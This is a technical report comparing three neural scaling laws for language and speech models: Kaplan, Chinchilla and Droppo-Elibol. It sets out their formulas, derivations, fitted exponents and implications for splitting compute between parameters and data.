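# Kaplan, Chinchilla and Droppo-Elibol scaling laws: their formulas, exponents and advice on allocation compared

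## What a scaling law predicts, and the three studies

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's performance from its size and the amount of data it is trained on. Such formulas matter most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because training one at full size costs so much that a laboratory can usually do it only once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to train many small, cheap models, fit a formula to their results and use it to predict the large model's performance before paying to train it.

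In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published the law that encouraged laboratories to build ever larger models. Droppo and Elibol (2021) adapted Kaplan's formula to speech in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) arrived at a law different from Kaplan's and gave different advice. Their law is usually called Chinchilla, after the model they built to test it.

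### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged about 1.4 tokens. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% on the right token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14%.

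Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss. Researchers can measure the loss on the training text or on text held back from training (the test loss). If training uses each passage only once, the two losses are equal on average, because the training loss on each passage is measured before the model has learned from it.

In this report, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data (tokens for text, hours for speech), and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). When counting N, Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors, while Hoffmann and colleagues include every parameter.

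For a transformer, the standard design for language models, a simple rule ties the three together:

C ≈ 6ND

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the 6. Nearly all the work in a transformer is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so a forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed a little. This takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size for every matrix. One gives the gradient for the matrix's parameters, and the other gives the gradient for its inputs, which earlier layers need to compute their own gradients. Together they add 4 operations per parameter per token, for a total of 6.

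The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. This omission rarely matters much. According to How To Scale Your Model, attention begins to dominate the compute when the text length reaches eight times the model's width, or about 64,000 tokens for a model about 8,000 wide. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the rule against a fuller count for six models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. D has to be the number of tokens the model processes, so a second pass over the same text counts again.

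### Power laws

The basic form in all three studies is the power law, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) writes as y = ax^b. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b log x, so a power law plotted on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope b. Multiplying x by a factor k always multiplies y by k^b, whatever the starting value of x.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.076, provided that data is plentiful. Doubling the number of parameters then multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. If a model has a loss of 4.00 nats, one doubling lowers it to 3.79, two lower it to 3.60, and ten, which make the model about a thousand times larger, lower it to 2.36. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which can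 obscure how much larger the model must be for each further reduction in loss.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) had already found that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The exponents were between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted −0.5 or −1. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) then combined model size and the amount of data in one formula for error, a power law in each plus a constant, and tested it on six image datasets and three text datasets.

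According to Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, no earlier theory could predict the exponents of a modern language model trained on natural text. Their theory does so for the case where data is the bottleneck, using how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more context. The predictions matched small-scale experiments on two text collections. The exponents in the three laws were measured rather than derived in this way, so a different set of models or a different fitting method can give different numbers.

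### The floor under the loss

A power law without an added constant cannot hold forever, because it would eventually bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and text is not that predictable. After the words "she opened the", even a perfect model would have to divide its probability among "door", "letter", "window" and many other words, so its loss would stay above zero. The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data is the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) connects both to information theory: under plausible assumptions, the irreducible loss estimates the entropy of the data (its built-in unpredictability), and the reducible loss approximates the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

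The floor changes the arithmetic of the last example. If 1.7 nats of a 2.7-nat loss are irreducible, removing 5% of the reducible loss lowers the total by only 0.05 nats, or less than 2%. If the reducible loss follows a power law, the total loss follows a curve that gradually flattens on the logarithmic graph. Over a short range the curve can easily look like a straight line, and fitting a straight line to it gives too small an exponent.

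Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trends had to level off, but they saw no sign of this in their data and did not include a minimum loss in their formulas. Two of their trends contradict each other when extended to around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. The researchers conjectured that the loss at that point, about 1.7 nats per token, might roughly equal the entropy of language, which would be that minimum, but they warned that the location of the crossing was highly uncertain.

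Droppo and Elibol had somewhat more direct evidence, though for speech. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older and quite different kind of network, and the same floor fitted the results of both. They took this as a hint that the floor comes from the data rather than the model. It is only a hint because nobody can train a model with unlimited parameters on unlimited data, so every published value of the irreducible loss is extrapolated from runs that stopped well above it.

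### The question behind the laws

A laboratory often knows its compute budget, C, in advance, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. It then has to choose the model's size, N, and the number of training tokens, D. With C fixed, the rule C ≈ 6ND means that doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can train on. A model that is too small cannot represent all the patterns in the text, however much text it trains on, while one that is too large uses up the compute before it has learned much. The loss is lowest at a size in between.

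Hoffmann and colleagues formally state the problem as finding the pair of N and D that gives the lowest loss, L(N, D), among all pairs that take compute C to train. That pair is compute-optimal. A scaling law supplies the function L, so we can use calculus to find this pair.

The Chinchilla paper's own test shows how much the split between parameters and training tokens can affect performance. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The 6ND rule gives about 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues treat as the same budget. Chinchilla scored higher on nearly every test they ran, including MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6%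 and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), so the split may not account for the whole difference.

"Optimal" here refers only to training compute. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so a company that expects heavy use may have good reason to choose a model smaller than the compute-optimal one and train it for longer.

### How the three studies were set up

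The three groups trained different models on different data, and they did not all measure the same thing. The table gives the setup behind each group's formula for loss as a function of model size and amount of data.

| | OpenAI, 2020 | Amazon Alexa, 2021 | DeepMind, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | WebText2, text from web pages | English voice commands and queries | MassiveText: web pages, books, news, code |
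| Models | Transformers, 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters | 21 transformers, 2 to 11 layers | Over 400 transformers, 70 million to over 16 billion parameters |
| Amount of data | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 134 to 23,000 hours | 5 to 500 billion tokens |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on test text, in nats per token | L1 error on held-out speech | Cross-entropy on training text, smoothed |
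| End of a run | When the test loss stopped falling | When the held-out loss began to rise, or after 1.5 million updates | After a number of tokens set in advance |

(Cross-entropy is the technical name for the loss in nats described above.)

Kaplan and colleagues wanted to find out which features of a language model affect its loss. For training data, they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had received at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that somebody found the page worthwhile. They found that, at a fixed number of parameters, varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. This allows a single number, the parameter count N, to represent the whole model.

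For the formula that combines model size and data, Kaplan et al. trained models on subsets of WebText2 of different sizes. D in that formula is therefore the size of the dataset, which a model might go through several times, so 6ND does not give the compute of those runs. They based their advice on compute on a separate formula, which uses the number of training steps instead of D.

Droppo and Elibol derived their law from models of speech rather than text. Their networks received recorded speech as a stream of sound measurements, 100 sets per second, and learned to predict the measurements for roughly the next tenth of a second. The L1 loss adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual measurements. Because it is not based on probabilities or measured in nats, its values cannot be compared with losses from the other two studies. The models were also small. Their formula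 for the parameters in each layer implies a range from about 0.4 million to 66 million, excluding the input and output stages. Droppo and Elibol wanted a way to tell whether a speech model was short of data or parameters, and how much of either it needed.

The Droppo-Elibol law belongs beside the other two because it combines the structure of Kaplan's formula with an irreducible loss like Chinchilla's. Kaplan's formula had no irreducible loss, which Droppo and Elibol thought acceptable for language but not for their speech data, so they generalised it to include one. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) have since fitted all three laws to the same small language models in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*.

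Hoffmann and colleagues had the narrowest aim, which was to find the best split of a compute budget. They also trained larger models. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. They used the training loss as a stand-in for the test loss, which was safe because no run in their analysis completed a full pass through MassiveText. For the same reason, D in their law is the number of tokens the model processed, so 6ND directly gives the compute used in each run.

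## The three formulas and how they differ

All three formulas have a term that shrinks as the model size, N, grows and a term that shrinks as the amount of data, D, grows. They differ in how they combine these terms and in how they treat the irreducible loss. The inner exponents, a and b, are the powers of N and D in these terms. The outer exponent, k, is the power to which the formula raises the sum of the terms.

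### Kaplan's formula

Kaplan and colleagues predict the loss as

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

N is the number of non-embedding parameters and D is the number of tokens in the dataset. Researchers fit the constants Nc, Dc, αN and αD to the results of training runs. With unlimited data, the loss falls as N^−αN, and with a model of unlimited size, it falls as D^−αD. Nc is the number of parameters at which a model with unlimited data would have a loss of 1 nat, and Dc is the number of tokens at which a model of unlimited size would have that loss.

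The inner exponents are a = αN/αD and b = 1, and the outer exponent is k = αD. The exponent a is a ratio because the outer power multiplies it by αD, which leaves αN.

Kaplan and colleagues chose this form to meet three requirements. One is that the formula must allow for changes in vocabulary or tokenization, which they expected to multiply every per-token loss by about the same factor, λ. Multiplying Nc by λ^(1/αN) and Dc by λ^(1/αD) multiplies the loss by λ and leaves both exponents unchanged. The values of Nc and Dc therefore depend on the tokenization, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them.

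They also required the formula to have the right limits. As N grows without bound with D fixed, the loss should approach the power law in D alone, because no model can learn everything about language from a finite dataset. Likewise, as D grows with N fixed, the loss should approach the power law in N alone, because a model of fixed size has limited capacity. These two power laws contain all four constants, so in principle they determine the formula.

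The last requirement is that, for a model of fixed size and a very large dataset, the loss should equal its limiting value plus a series in whole-number powers of 1/D. A dataset is a sample, and the variance of an average over a sample shrinks as 1/D. If overfitting comes from this sampling noise and the loss varies smoothly with it, the extra loss should also shrink as 1/D. This requirement sets b to 1 and explains why N and D enter the formula differently.

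Kaplan and colleagues had less confidence in this argument than in the other two. It assumes that sampling noise outweighs other sources of variation, such as the small batches used in each training step. They mention a symmetric alternative, in which N and D each have their own inner exponent and the outer exponent is free, but it lacks the series in 1/D and needs a fifth constant. They thought the best reason to accept their own formula was that it fitted the data well, except on their smallest dataset, of about 20 million tokens, which a model passed through in only 40 updates.

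### Chinchilla's formula

Hoffmann and colleagues use a plain sum:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, including embeddings, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. E is the irreducible loss. A and B set the size of the other two terms, and α and β determine how fast those terms shrink. The inner exponents are therefore a = α and b = β, and the outer exponent is k = 1.

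The justification starts from three predictors of the next token. Let f* be the best predictor of any kind, f_N the best transformer with N parameters, and f_ND the transformer that results from one pass through D tokens. The loss of the trained model is then

L(f_ND) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_ND) − L(f_N)]

This equation always holds because the added and subtracted terms cancel. L(f*), the entropy of the text, corresponds to E. The first bracket is the loss due to limited model size, and the second is the loss due to training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample.

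Deriving the formula from this identity requires further assumptions. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theory on two-layer networks, which suggests that the loss due to limited size falls as 1/N^½. For the loss due to incomplete training, they cite a theoretical result that the error of optimisation methods of this kind can fall no faster than 1/D^½. They fitted both exponents to their data, and both came out below ½.

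The formula is a plain sum because Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the difference between f_ND and f_N, which comes from incomplete training, depends on D alone. It could also depend on N, since a large network might learn more or less efficiently than a small one, but theory leads them to expect a rate of learning that does not depend on the number of parameters. This assumption is hard to check by watching models train. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens, but a plain sum also predicts this, because a larger model has a smaller size term and can reach the same total with a larger data term, which means fewer tokens.

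Rosenfeld and colleagues had arrived at the same sum in a different way, and Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, credits them with it. Rosenfeld and colleagues listed properties that a formula for error should have. For example, the error should level off if only the model or only the dataset grows, and should never rise as either grows. Their general formula lets the coefficient and exponent of the data term vary with model size, and those of the size term vary with the amount of data. They then held these constant to get a simpler formula, and said they were not claiming it was the true relationship.

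The plain sum is therefore a simplification in both derivations. Sarkar, in *Origins and Design of Neural Scaling Laws*, calls Chinchilla's formula a "structured empirical ansatz" (an educated guess at an equation's form) rather than a theorem. The same description suits Kaplan's formula.

### Droppo and Elibol's formula

Droppo and Elibol put the irreducible loss inside the bracket:

L(N, D) = [L∞^(1/α) + (NC/N)^(αN/α) + (DC/D)^(αD/α)]^α

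L∞ is the irreducible loss, and D is in hours of speech. NC, DC, αN and αD play the same roles as in Kaplan's formula, at least while the loss is far above L∞. The sixth constant, α, is the outer exponent and is unrelated to the α in Chinchilla's formula. The inner exponents are a = αN/α and b = αD/α, which Kricheli and colleagues write as γN and γD.

Droppo and Elibol added the irreducible loss that Kaplan's formula leaves out, along with what they call "a slight change of variables". *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* had already included an irreducible loss, but not in a formula with both N and D. Droppo and Elibol give no theoretical reason for putting the irreducible loss inside the bracket, and rely on the formula's good match with their 21 speech models.

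Droppo and Elibol's change of variables matters more than their description suggests. Kaplan's formula uses αD both as the outer exponent and as the exponent for data, which sets b to 1. Droppo and Elibol use a separate constant for the outer exponent, so b can take any value and the loss no longer needs to expand in whole-number powers of 1/D. If L∞ is zero, their formula is the symmetric alternative that Kaplan and colleagues rejected.

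Droppo and Elibol are also inconsistent about where the irreducible loss goes. When only data or only model size is scarce, they add it outside the power, as in L(N) = L∞ + (NC/N)^αN. Their combined formula reduces to this with unlimited data only if α = 1, yet they use the same constants in both. For a model with 10 million parameters and unlimited data, those constants give a loss of about 0.63 in the one-variable formula and 0.32 in the combined one, so the two formulas cannot both be right. They compared the combined formula with the 21 models.

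### How the formulas are related

Droppo and Elibol's formula contains the other two as special cases. Setting α = 1 removes the outer power and turns the exponents 1/α, αN/α and αD/α into 1, αN and αD:

L = L∞ + (NC/N)^αN + (DC/D)^αD

This is Chinchilla's formula, with E = L∞, A = NC^αN and B = DC^αD. Its exponents α and β are here called αN and αD.

Setting L∞ = 0 and α = αD instead removes the irreducible loss and makes the inner exponent for data equal to 1:

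L = [(NC/N)^(αN/αD) + DC/D]^αD

The Droppo-Elibol formula has six constants. Fixing one of them gives Chinchilla's formula, which has five, and fixing two gives Kaplan's, which has four. Neither of these smaller formulas is a special case of the other, because Chinchilla's has no adjustable outer exponent and Kaplan's has no irreducible loss.

There is another way to build a formula that contains both, which is to keep the free outer exponent but add the irreducible loss outside the bracket:

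L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) used this form to study small models trained to imitate larger ones. The paper notes that the form gives Chinchilla's formula when k = 1 and Kaplan's when b = 1, although Kaplan's also needs E = 0. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) proposed the same form as a general law for language models. The form has six constants, like Droppo and Elibol's formula, but the two give the same losses only if the irreducible loss is zero or k = 1.

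### Unlimited data, unlimited size, or both

Setting D or N to infinity makes the corresponding term vanish. Kaplan's formula reduces to (Nc/N)^αN with unlimited data and to (Dc/D)^αD with unlimited model size. If both are unlimited, the predicted loss is zero.

In Chinchilla's formula, unlimited data leaves E + A/N^α, unlimited size leaves E + B/D^β, and both together leave E. Droppo and Elibol's formula also ends at a floor. With unlimited data it becomes

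L = [L∞^(1/α) + (NC/N)^(αN/α)]^α

With unlimited size, the data term takes the place of the size term, and with both unlimited the loss is L∞.

All three formulas fail at the opposite extreme, as N or D approaches zero. The predicted loss goes to infinity, but a model that has learned nothing can spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary, which gives a loss of only about 10.8 nats for Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Rosenfeld and colleagues built this starting level into their full formula by wrapping the sum in another function, chosen for convenience. None of the three laws has such a correction, so they apply only to models that have already learned a good deal.

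The formulas also differ in how fast the loss approaches its limit as data grows. For a model of fixed size, the gap between the loss and its limiting value eventually shrinks as 1/D in Kaplan's formula and as 1/D^β in Chinchilla's. Sarkar describes theoretical work predicting that the gap shrinks as 1/D when size is fixed and data is very plentiful, but more slowly when size is effectively unlimited. This favours Kaplan's formula, which matches both predictions, whereas Chinchilla's has the same exponent, β, in both cases.

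The support is limited, however. The same theory predicts that, with data fixed, the gap shrinks as 1/N for very large models, whereas in Kaplan's formula it shrinks as 1/N^(αN/αD), with a fitted exponent of about 0.74. The experiments Sarkar cites used image datasets and an artificial task in which one network learns to imitate another. Sarkar also warns that real networks may not satisfy the theory's smoothness assumptions.

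### Approaching the floor

Droppo and Elibol's formula puts the irreducible loss inside the bracket, which changes the shape of the curve. With unlimited data, the formula is L = (F + X)^α, where F = L∞^(1/α) is the floor term and X = (NC/N)^(αN/α) is the size term.

Far above the floor, X is much larger than F, so we can ignore F:

L ≈ X^α = (NC/N)^αN

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line that falls with slope αN. Near the floor, X is much smaller than F. We can then use the approximation (1 + x)^α ≈ 1 + αx, which holds for small x:

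L = F^α (1 + X/F)^α ≈ L∞ + α F^(α−1) X

Only X depends on N here, so the reducible loss falls as N^(−αN/α), which is faster than N^(−αN) if α is less than 1. For example, suppose α = 0.5 and αN = 0.2. If the loss is far above the floor, making the model ten times larger multiplies the whole loss by about 0.63. If the loss is near the floor, the same increase multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.40.

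In Chinchilla's formula, by contrast, the reducible loss of a model with unlimited data is A/N^α, with the same exponent at every scale. The form that Busbridge et al. and Videau et al. use also has a constant exponent, ak.

The outer exponent also determines how sharply the curve bends. The size term equals the floor term when X = F, and the loss at that point is 2^α times the irreducible loss L∞. If α = 1, this is twice L∞, so the curve begins to flatten well above L∞. In the speech fit, α was only about 0.014, so the loss at that point is less than 1% above L∞. The predicted loss therefore follows an almost straight line until it is very close to L∞ and then levels off abruptly.

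### Does more data make a larger model more useful?

The outer exponent also determines how shortages of parameters and data combine. Suppose a model would have a loss of 3 nats if only its size were limited, and the same loss if only its data were limited. With no irreducible loss and k = 1, the two losses add up to 6 nats. With k = 0.1, which is close to Kaplan's value, the combined loss is 3 × 2^0.1, or about 3.2 nats. As k approaches zero, the loss approaches the larger of the two values, so only the scarcer resource matters. Adding parameters then does little to lower the loss until data is no longer the bottleneck.

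The mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, expresses this precisely. It measures how the effect of adding parameters changes as the amount of data grows. To calculate it, let u be the whole sum inside the bracket, so that L = u^k. Let X be the size term and Y the data term, with X′ the derivative of X with respect to N and Y′ the derivative of Y with respect to D. Differentiating with respect to N gives

∂L/∂N = k u^(k−1) X′

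X′ does not depend on D, so differentiating again, with respect to D, affects only u:

∂²L/∂N∂D = k(k−1) u^(k−2) X′ Y′

Both terms shrink as N and D grow, so X′ and Y′ are negative and their product is positive. Since u is also positive, the sign of the mixed derivative depends only on k(k−1). For Chinchilla, k = 1 and the mixed derivative is zero. For the other two formulas, it is negative when the outer exponent k is between 0 and 1, as it was in both original fits, and would be positive if k were above 1. Videau and colleagues derive the same expression with the irreducible loss outside the bracket, because a constant added there disappears on differentiation.

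A larger model lowers the loss, so ∂L/∂N is negative. A negative mixed derivative means that ∂L/∂N becomes more negative as data is added, so increasing either model size or data lowers the loss more when the other is larger. In an additive law, the improvement from a larger model does not depend on the amount of data.

Kaplan's published constants give the following losses, in nats per token:

| | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens |
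|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 2.96 | 2.79 |
| 1 billion parameters | 2.79 | 2.42 |

Making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by 0.16 nats with 1 billion tokens and by 0.37 nats with 10 billion. With Chinchilla's published constants, the same change in size lowers the loss by 0.42 nats in both cases. (Losses from the two studies are not directly comparable. The difference that matters here is that the improvement depends on the amount of data in one formula and not in the other.)

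Videau and colleagues explain the problem with keeping Chinchilla's sum and adding a term that depends on both N and D, such as G/(N^μ D^ν). The mixed derivative is negative only if G is negative, but a negative G makes the extra term rise as the model grows. If μ is smaller than α, this rise eventually outweighs the fall in A/N^α, and the formula predicts that making a large model still larger will increase its loss. An outer exponent avoids this problem because the predicted loss falls with both N and D for any positive k.

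The coupling between model size and data also depends on whether the irreducible loss is inside the bracket. In Droppo and Elibol's formula, u includes an irreducible-loss term. As the loss approaches its irreducible value, that term dominates u, so u hardly changes as N and D grow. The reducible loss then becomes almost a plain sum of a size term and a data term, and the coupling fades. With the irreducible loss outside the bracket, the coupling stays just as strong relative to the reducible loss, however small the reducible loss gets.

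### The formulas side by side

| | Kaplan | Chinchilla | Droppo-Elibol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of constants | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Inner exponents (a, b) | αN/αD, 1 | α, β | αN/α, αD/α |
| Outer exponent (k) | αD | 1 | α |
| Place of the floor | No floor | Added to the two terms | Inside the bracket |
| Loss with unlimited data | (Nc/N)^αN | E + A/N^α | [L∞^(1/α) + (NC/N)^(αN/α)]^α |
| Loss with unlimited size | (Dc/D)^αD | E + B/D^β | [L∞^(1/α) + (DC/D)^(αD/α)]^α |
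| Loss with both unlimited | 0 | E | L∞ |
| Coupling of N and D | Coupled | Additive | Coupled unless α = 1 |
| Mixed derivative | Negative if 0 < αD < 1 | Zero | Negative if 0 < α < 1 |

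## The fitted exponents and why they cannot be compared directly

The exponent for model size is 0.076 in Kaplan's law, 0.34 in Chinchilla's and 0.016 in Droppo and Elibol's. These exponents cannot be compared directly because they describe different losses. Making a model ten times larger lowers the whole loss by 16% in Kaplan's law, but in Chinchilla's it lowers only the reducible loss, by 54%. In Droppo and Elibol's law, it lowers the loss for predicting sound by 4%. Much of the apparent conflict between Kaplan and Chinchilla disappears when both exponents describe the same quantity.

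### The published constants

| Fit | Model size | Data | Irreducible loss | Outer exponent | Inner exponents (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, separate fits | αN = 0.076, Nc = 8.8 × 10¹³ | αD = 0.095, Dc = 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens | None | – | – |
| Kaplan, joint fit | αN = 0.076, Nc = 6.4 × 10¹³ | αD = 0.103, Dc = 1.8 × 10¹³ tokens | None | 0.103 | 0.74, 1 |
| Chinchilla | α = 0.34, A = 406.4 | β = 0.28, B = 410.7 | E = 1.69 | 1 | 0.34, 0.28 |
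| Droppo-Elibol | αN = 0.01601, NC = 9.410 × 10⁻²⁵ | αD = 0.01946, DC = 7.350 × 10⁻²³ hours | L∞ = 0.316 | 0.01363 | 1.17, 1.43 |

Kaplan and colleagues estimated their constants twice. For the separate fits, they got αN from models of many sizes trained on all of WebText2, and αD from a single model of about 700 million parameters trained on subsets of it. For the joint fit, they estimated all four constants together from runs that varied both model size and data. The joint fit raised αD from 0.095 to 0.103 and cut Dc to a third of its earlier value, but the predictions changed little. For a model of unlimited size and a billion tokens, the separate constants give a loss of 2.82 nats and the joint constants 2.74. A change in an exponent can offset a change in its scale constant, so comparing either one alone can mislead.

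Rounding matters for the same reason. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded their exponents to two decimal places, while *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* gives them as 0.3392 and 0.2849. At 10 billion tokens, the data term is 0.65 nats with β = 0.28 and 0.58 nats with β = 0.2849. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication, later revised the constants, mainly by raising β to about 0.37.

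Units do not affect the exponents. Measuring speech in seconds instead of hours, for example, would multiply DC by 3,600 but leave αD unchanged.

The irreducible losses do depend on units. Chinchilla's E of 1.69 nats per token is almost the same as the 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues conjectured for the entropy of language, but the match may owe a lot to luck. The two groups used different text, and Chinchilla's vocabulary had 32,000 tokens while Kaplan's had 50,257. A smaller vocabulary usually splits the same passage into more tokens, which leaves less to predict in each one. Kaplan's figure was also highly uncertain.

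### Total loss and reducible loss

With unlimited data, Chinchilla's formula is L = E + R, where R = A/N^α is the reducible loss. On logarithmic axes, the total loss falls with a slope of

−d log L / d log N = α × R/(E + R)

The slope is therefore the exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that is reducible. Kaplan's formula has no irreducible loss, so the share is 1 and the slope is αN at every size. In Chinchilla's formula the share shrinks as the model grows. At 10 million parameters, half of the loss is reducible, and the slope is 0.17. At 100 million parameters the reducible share is 31% and the slope is 0.11, and at 1 billion they are 17% and 0.06. The slope passes through Kaplan's value of 0.076 at about 390 million parameters. (These slopes are arithmetic from the published constants, not measurements.)

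This removes the contradiction between 0.076 and 0.34, but it doesn't explain why Kaplan and colleagues saw a straight line over about six orders of magnitude in model size when Chinchilla's slope falls by almost two thirds between 10 million and 1 billion parameters.

The way each group counted parameters accounts for most of the difference. Kaplan's N leaves out the embedding tables, which hold most of the parameters in a very small model and grow much more slowly than the rest. When Kaplan's N rises tenfold in such a model, the total rises by much less. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* fitted a conversion to Chinchilla's models, in which the total is N + 47,491 × N^(1/3) for N non-embedding parameters. Putting that total into Chinchilla's formula gives the slopes in the right-hand column:

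| N | Slope if N counts all parameters | Slope if N leaves out embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 100 million | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Most of the loss is reducible in small models, but the embeddings dilute the effect of a larger N. As models grow, this dilution becomes negligible, but a smaller share of the loss is reducible. The two effects happen to offset each other, so with Kaplan's way of counting, Chinchilla's formula stays within about 3% of a straight line from 100,000 to 1 billion parameters. The line's slope is about 0.086, not far from 0.076. The calculation is rough because it extends Chinchilla's formula to models far smaller than any Hoffmann and colleagues trained, but it shows how Kaplan and colleagues could have seen a straight line even if the loss has a floor.

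Subtracting an irreducible loss from Kaplan's fitted line also brings the exponents closer together. If the irreducible loss is 1.7 nats, the remaining loss falls with an average exponent of 0.17 between 10 million and 100 million parameters, and 0.22 between 100 million and 1 billion.

The exponents for data differ for the same reason. With a model of unlimited size, Chinchilla's β of 0.28 gives a slope in total loss of about 0.12 at 1 billion tokens and 0.08 at 10 billion. Kaplan's exponent of 0.095 falls between the two. This comparison is less exact than the one for model size because the two laws define D differently.

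Kaplan's paper contains an even larger gap of this kind. Its formula for training time is

L(N, S) = (Nc/N)^αN + (Sc/S)^αS

where S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. The fitted αN is 0.077 and αS is 0.76. It would be wrong to conclude that extra steps are ten times as effective as extra parameters. For a model of a given size, the first term acts as a floor, and αS describes only the loss above it.

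### Fitting without a floor

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested how omitting the irreducible loss affects a fit. They used six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, all trained on 300 billion tokens of the same text. Earlier researchers had fitted the losses with a pure power law in model size. Adding a constant for the irreducible loss nearly doubled the exponent and cut the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten.

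Adding a constant nearly always improves a fit, and six points are a weak test of a curve with three constants. Still, a tenfold drop in error is large for one extra constant, and the change is in the direction the slope formula predicts. Barkeshli and colleagues expect the same to hold for an exponent of 0.07, also from a fit without a floor, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*.

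Barkeshli and colleagues point out that subtracting the floor, E, first and then fitting a straight line to what remains requires a very accurate estimate of E, which usually comes only from fitting the whole curve. With Chinchilla's constants, a model with 10 billion parameters and unlimited data has a reducible loss of only 0.16 nats, so an error of 0.05 in E would change it by almost a third.

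A single exponent may not describe the data even when the formula includes a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues reanalyzed 240 of Chinchilla's training runs, using values that the replication had recovered from the published paper. They fitted a separate floor, coefficient and data exponent for each model size. With two extreme outliers excluded, the exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. The mean squared error was 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ for Chinchilla's five-constant formula.

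Much of that improvement comes from having many more constants, as Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge. A better test is to predict runs that the fit has not seen. They held back a fifth of the runs at a time and found that a small neural network, trained to predict loss from N and D, had roughly half the error of Chinchilla's formula on those runs. They recommend such a network over the formula for finding the best split of compute, although it provides no interpretable constants. On this evidence, Chinchilla's β is better understood as an average over model sizes than as a universal constant.

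The exponent can also change with the training setup. Barkeshli and colleagues found a mean exponent for model size of 0.35, close to Chinchilla's, in one set of two-layer transformers and 0.50 in another. The second set used a different rule for scaling initial weights and learning rates with network width, as well as shorter passages and smaller batches, so we can't tell which of these differences changed the exponent.

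### Loss against compute

Both Kaplan's and Chinchilla's laws also imply a relationship between compute and the lowest loss that it can buy. In Chinchilla's formula, the size and data terms stay in a fixed proportion along the compute-optimal path. To shrink both by a factor r, N must grow by r^(1/α) and D by r^(1/β). Since C = 6ND, compute must grow by r^(1/α + 1/β), and the reducible loss therefore falls as C^−γ, where

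γ = 1/(1/α + 1/β) = αβ/(α + β)

The published constants give γ ≈ 0.155. The table compares this with the other estimates.

| Fit | Loss that the exponent describes | Exponent | Compute needed to halve that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, fixed batch size | Total | 0.057 | 190,000 times |
| Kaplan, adjusted for batch size | Total | 0.050 | 1 million times |
| Chinchilla, original constants | Reducible | 0.155 | 90 times |
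| Chinchilla, corrected constants | Reducible | 0.178 | 50 times |
| Droppo-Elibol, transformers | Reducible (speech) | 0.197 | 34 times |
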